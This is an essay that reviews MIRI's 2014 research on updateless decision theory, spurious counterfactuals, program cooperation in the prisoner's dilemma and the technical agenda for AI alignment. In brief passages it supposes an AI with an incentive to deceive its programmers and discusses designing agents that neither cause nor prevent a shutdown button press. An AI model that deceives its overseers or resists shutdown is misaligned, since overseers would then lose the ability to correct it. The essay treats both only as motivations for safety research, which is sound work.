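The decision theory reports were mostly about making UDT precise. Counterfactual mugging shows how UDT differs from more familiar theories. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. A UDT agent therefore pays, whereas an agent using Yudkowsky's related timeless decision theory does not, according to the Alignment Forum article *Updateless Decision Theory*.

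Comparing policies in this way requires logical counterfactuals. In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev proposed a model that replaces them with proofs. The agent has access to its own code and the rules of its world. For each action, it looks for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this much", then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) showed how this can fail in a very easy problem, where the agent can take $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so if the agent does not take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true. The agent might find a proof of that statement before the proof it ought to use. An agent that knows the order of its own search can reason as follows.

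1. "If I take the $5, I get $5" is provable.
2. Suppose it is also provable that I take the $5. Then it is provable that I do not take the $10, and so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is provable too.
3. I would find that proof before any other about the $10. I would then compare $5 with $0 and take the $5.
4. So if it is provable that I take the $5, I take the $5.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that it takes the $5, and it does. Everything it has proved is true, but the statement about the $10 is true only because the agent acted on it, which makes it a "spurious" counterfactual.

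*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from the December 2013 workshop, traced the failure to the comparison between actions. An agent that only has to prove that its action achieves a goal avoids the problem because the proof is about the action it takes, but an agent that maximises utility also needs proofs about actions it will not take. The problem may also affect realistic agents, which can seldom prove that an action is the best one available. Fallenstein found the same weakness in an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better. If the fallback is to take the $10, the agent might prove "if I take the $10, I get $1" and take the $5 instead.

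### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov had suggested a repair, called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent never finds such a proof, because its action would make the proved statement false. It therefore cannot prove that it will leave the $10, and the spurious argument fails without that step.

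Benson-Tilsen did not find the rule fully satisfying, since the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It was also unclear whether a UDT agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule, which is a tiling question. The rule also does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The natural equivalent is to take any action that has probability 0, but in the probabilistic logic from the 2012 workshop, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal amount.

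In the report, Benson-Tilsen asked whether some other order of search would work as well. The report's agents can consult an oracle that correctly answers whether any given statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen showed that the agent always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list, and gave a way to predict its choice from those payoffs.

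In the example, an agent that first tries $5 for the five and $0 for the ten ends up with $5. If it first tries $10 for the ten, it takes the $10. When the agent does not know the payoffs in advance, it can guarantee the best result only by trying the highest possible payoff first for every action. This is equivalent to playing chicken. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action had the highest possible payoff. It would then take the action it had proved it would not take, which is impossible if the proof system is sound.

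Benson-Tilsen called the result "some small evidence" that agents may have to limit their self-knowledge if they are logically omniscient, as an agent with an oracle for provability nearly is. Benson-Tilsen therefore cited the problem as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, and pointed to Christiano's report as current work on such a theory. A reasoner that does not know what its own algorithm will do might be able to consider the alternatives without contradicting its beliefs.

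Benson-Tilsen later wrote a post with a more general result, meant to make the paper obsolete. It dropped the assumption that the agent searches through payoffs in a fixed order. Suppose an agent learns about its world only by asking which payoffs provably follow from each action, and reaches a decision whatever consistent answers it gets. If such an agent makes the best choice in every simple world, where each action has a fixed payoff, it must play chicken with each action and otherwise take the one with the highest provable payoff. If the agent does not play chicken with some action, Löb's theorem again implies that there is a simple world in which it provably avoids that action, and a large reward for the action would make this a mistake.

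The analysis does not cover worlds with several such agents, which Benson-Tilsen considered the most interesting. When another agent has its own oracle, it may be impossible to prove any consequences.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code and reason about each other. Its six authors credit the April 2013 workshop, and all of them attended again in May 2014.

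Earlier researchers had found that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everyone else. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the two defect. Simulating the opponent also fails if the opponent does the same, because each simulation contains another without end.

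FairBot, the first program in the 2014 paper, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection may also look consistent. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Slepnev had proved this result earlier in an unpublished draft. It holds even if the two programs are in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems.

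FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault, since many things that are not agents in any interesting sense behave like unconditional cooperators. Their example was a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker, which nobody would repay by infecting their friends.

Their second program, PrudentBot, therefore also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against unconditional cooperators, and cannot be exploited by any opponent. The extra proof needs the original proof system plus an axiom that this system is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof of cooperation, and without the axiom PrudentBot could not prove that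 no such proof exists.

PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues described an opponent, TrollBot, that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. They also said their results do not show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round, because real agents cannot exchange perfectly reliable copies of their code and the proofs might take impractically long to find. Critch's 2016 paper extended robust cooperation to programs with limited resources. Researchers still use FairBot as a model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, from December 2025, derives cooperation between two FairBots from Löb's theorem.

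## What the technical agenda took from this work

MIRI released the technical agenda on 23 December 2014, seven months after the workshop. MIRI had spent most of its research effort that year on attracting new researchers and making the material easier for them to learn, and it gave this as the main reason for writing the agenda. The agenda is mostly a list of open problems. Soares and Fallenstein describe each one in a few lines and cite a longer discussion.

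### Three challenges and six topics

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. It divides the task of building one into three challenges, which lead to six research topics.

| Challenge | Topic | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given | Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? |
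| | Decision theory | What would follow if a fixed program chose something else? |
| | Logical uncertainty | What probabilities should a reasoner with limited time give to mathematical statements? |
| | Vingean reflection | How can an agent come to trust a smarter successor? |
| Making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes | Error-tolerant design | What preferences would make an agent shut down at the press of a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press? |
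| Specifying beneficial goals | Value learning | How can an agent notice that its training examples leave something important open? |

Four of the six topics fall under the first challenge because Soares and Fallenstein thought it offered the most questions that people could already work on. MIRI's 2014 reports covered three of those four. The topics also depend on one another. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of logical uncertainty was probably necessary for a good theory of counterfactuals and for describing how an agent learns about a world it is part of.

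They chose problems by four criteria:

- The problem is tractable, meaning that it is concrete enough for someone to make progress immediately.
- It is uncrowded. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many people were already working on it.
- It is focused on tools for building aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general.
- People cannot safely delegate it to machines. A capable AI would have its own reasons to improve its eyesight, so computer vision can be left to it. But an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers cannot be trusted to remove that incentive.

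Logical uncertainty and decision theory do not obviously meet the third criterion. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that these topics can sound like general AI theory, and that progress on them might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They answered with an analogy to chess, in which Claude Shannon described ideal play in 1950 as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it can say what a practical shortcut should approximate. Without a similar account of good reasoning, they argued, designers would have to rely on intuition to judge whether a powerful system would keep behaving well outside its tests.

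The analogy explains why theory would be useful for safety, but it does not show that theory would help safety more than it helps AI development in general. Soares and Fallenstein asserted that the theory would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design. In a later version they changed this to "markedly easier" and added that it was unclear whether the problems could be fully solved.

The later version is titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI explained that the new title would distinguish this agenda from a second one, on machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel. The paper was due to appear in a Springer anthology in 2017. Soares and Fallenstein moved the four criteria from the end to the beginning but kept the same citations in the sections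 on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. They had also edited the text under its old title. The announcement quotes them as writing that a solid theoretical understanding is "necessary" for confidence in an aligned system, whereas the later text uses "important".

### What Soares and Fallenstein cited

The citations show how much of the agenda's material came from the May workshop.

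| Work cited | Where it came from | What the agenda uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers* | May 2014 workshop | Vingean reflection: a step towards models that use probability |
| Soares, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* | No workshop credited | The same |
| Fallenstein and Soares, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* | No workshop credited | The same, and partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle |
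| Christiano's report on non-omniscience | No workshop credited | Logical uncertainty: what consistency requires, and a candidate prior |
| Sawin and Demski's theorem | July 2013 workshop | Logical uncertainty: a limit on which priors a program can approximate |
| Barasz and colleagues, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* | April 2013 workshop | Decision theory: a reason for optimism |

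Soares and Fallenstein cite Yudkowsky's report once, in a sentence that also cites two other works and doesn't describe the findings of any of the three. *Loudness*, the workshop's other report, is not in their reference list. Its subject, how to act when unsure what one ought to want, is among their open problems, but they refer readers to William MacAskill's doctoral thesis.

Christiano's report has a larger part in the agenda. Apart from the supporting papers, it is the only MIRI report that the agenda recommends for discussion of one of its open problems, how a limited reasoner can approximate a fully consistent one.

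The decision theory section raises the question of when another program should count as a copy of the agent. The other program might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or do the same thing as the agent only 98 per cent of the time. Robust cooperation partly handles the first case, since two FairBots cooperate even if their languages differ, but it offers little help with the second.

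Benson-Tilsen's report on UDT is not in the agenda's reference list either, but the 2015 version of the supporting paper on decision theory cites it.

### The supporting papers

Six papers discuss the topics in more detail.

| Paper | Authors | Released |
|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong | By about October 2014 |
| *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | Soares and Fallenstein | 16 December 2014 |
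| *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* | Soares and Fallenstein | 9 January 2015 |
| *Vingean Reflection* | Fallenstein and Soares | 15 January 2015 |
| *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* | Soares | 2015 |
| *The Value Learning Problem* | Soares | 2015 |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains why an AI might not repair a bad decision theory by itself, an argument that the agenda only hints at. The paper starts with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action.

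In their example, an AI that trades shares has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the AI for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The request explains this rule. An AI using evidential decision theory reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million instead of $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying cannot prevent a scandal. Such an AI gets the request whenever there is no scandal, so it loses about $100 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that always refuses.

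Causal decision theory gets this case right but fails in another. A researcher can release a virus that will cost the AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases it only when confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an AI using causal decision theory pays. The researcher expects this and releases the virus. An AI that follows the best policy, as UDT recommends, would refuse to pay, so the researcher doesn't release the virus.

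Soares and Fallenstein showed that a program using causal decision theory would only partly correct such failures, even if it could notice them and rewrite itself. Suppose it learns that someone is going to copy it and make the two copies play the prisoner's dilemma. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If it can do so only after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged, because its rewrite has no causal effect on the other copy.

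The program would correct how it handles situations that begin after the rewrite, but not those that began earlier. A blackmailer who already has the program's original code can exploit this. The blackmailer predicts the program's behavior from that code, and the program treats that prediction as fixed. It therefore assigns no value to committing itself to refuse, and it might even pay $49 million to avoid an improvement that would make it refuse.

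This is good support for the criterion about delegation, at least for a program that follows causal decision theory strictly. The argument does not show whether a practical AI would follow the theory closely enough to have the same flaw.

Soares and Fallenstein also thought UDT was unfinished. In a game they took from Slepnev, a person and an AI each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person, knowing that the AI is an excellent predictor, writes 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1, so its greater predictive power leaves it worse off.

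The paper on logical uncertainty reviews earlier results and sets out open problems. It lists eight properties that a logical prior might have, according to Eisenstat's *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* (2015). Participants at the December 2013 workshop had worked with four.

In the abstract of MIRI's paper on Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Soares explained why they concentrated on agents that use proofs. They wanted a formal model in which an agent reasons about its successor in general terms, without predicting the successor's actions in detail. They argued that expected utility maximization, as researchers commonly use it, does not allow this, because the agent has to work out what its successor would do in every situation. This may partly explain why the May workshop's report, which was about expected utility maximizers, has such a small place in the agenda.

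### Meeting researchers outside MIRI

MIRI also tried to reach researchers in person. Attendees at a July 2014 meeting in Oxford discussed a technical agenda. MIRI had also started MIRIx, a programme in which mathematicians and computer scientists run their own groups to study MIRI's research problems. MIRI reported that by early 2015 there were 14 active groups and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. It was beginning to pay particularly productive members to do research part-time.

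On 14 February 2015, for example, Eisenstat emailed notes to one of these groups, which planned to continue with three papers it had already discussed. He wanted to list the properties a logical prior might have and check which of the proposed priors had them. He also wanted a similar list for logical counterfactuals, because decision theory needs them. The December 2013 workshop had done much the same work, but people could now start from a published overview.

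In the summer of 2015 MIRI held six introductory workshops on the agenda's topics. About 25 promising researchers had confirmed that they were interested and available before MIRI had sent all the invitations. Most of them had never been to a MIRI workshop, whereas the participants in the May 2014 workshop were all veterans.

It is hard to tell how much the agenda contributed to this growth. MIRI counted the 85 MIRIx participants only a few months after releasing the agenda, and also credited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with explaining why the field should exist. MIRI also hosted visiting researchers in 2014, including Demski, Benson-Tilsen, Stiennon and Garrabrant. It still judged that its research programme had grown less than it had hoped, mostly because it had too few staff to run new recruitment projects.

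### Whether problems in formal logic matter for real AI

The Löbian obstacle affects agents that rely on proofs, but hardly anyone expected a real AI to decide everything by proof. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged this in the abstract of *Vingean Reflection* and called proof-based agents the best formal model then available.

In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein defended the work on the same two grounds as in their conference paper: an AI might want proofs before making a dangerous change to itself, and some of the difficulties reappear when an agent uses probabilities, as in Fallenstein's note on the procrastination paradox. They added that people already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software.

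Neither reason is conclusive. Engineers can verify an autopilot because they can state precisely what it should do. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that checking whether a military drone obeys its rules of engagement is very different from checking an artificial general that runs a whole war. A smarter successor is more like the general. Fallenstein's note concerns only one early probabilistic logic.

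A reader raised a different objection in the comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the post for discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought that safety and capability would have to develop together. In the reader's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

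In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted the theory to come first because they thought that developers might well build a smarter-than-human system from methods they did not fully understand, and probably could not align such a system. This is a reason to try, but it does not show that the attempt would succeed without real systems to study.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. That year it collected reviews of three MIRI papers and published them as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflection in a formal logical system, a topic closely related to the Löbian obstacle. One external and two internal reviewers assessed it.

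In a response published by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher agreed that advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based" and said the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. But the researcher expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems where it could work out only a few of the consequences of what it knew, and so would have to manage uncertainty about the rest. The researcher thought a theory of probabilistic reasoning under those limits would make it easier to design systems that people could understand in a principled way.

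This claim is more modest than the one about autopilots. It does not require an AI to use formal proofs, because logic serves only as a precise setting for studying limited reasoners. It also makes logical uncertainty more important than the Löbian obstacle. But it still depends on whether a theory of ideal reasoning would help anyone understand a system that engineers built some other way.

Logical induction, which MIRI announced in September 2016, was the kind of theory the response described. MIRI called the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical" and compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from observations. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but MIRI credited it with inspiring practical techniques that combine many predictors. MIRI hoped that logical induction would also lead to new practical techniques.

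Work on tiling has also moved away from formal proof, although in 2025 Demski and colleagues still gave safety as their reason for studying tiling.
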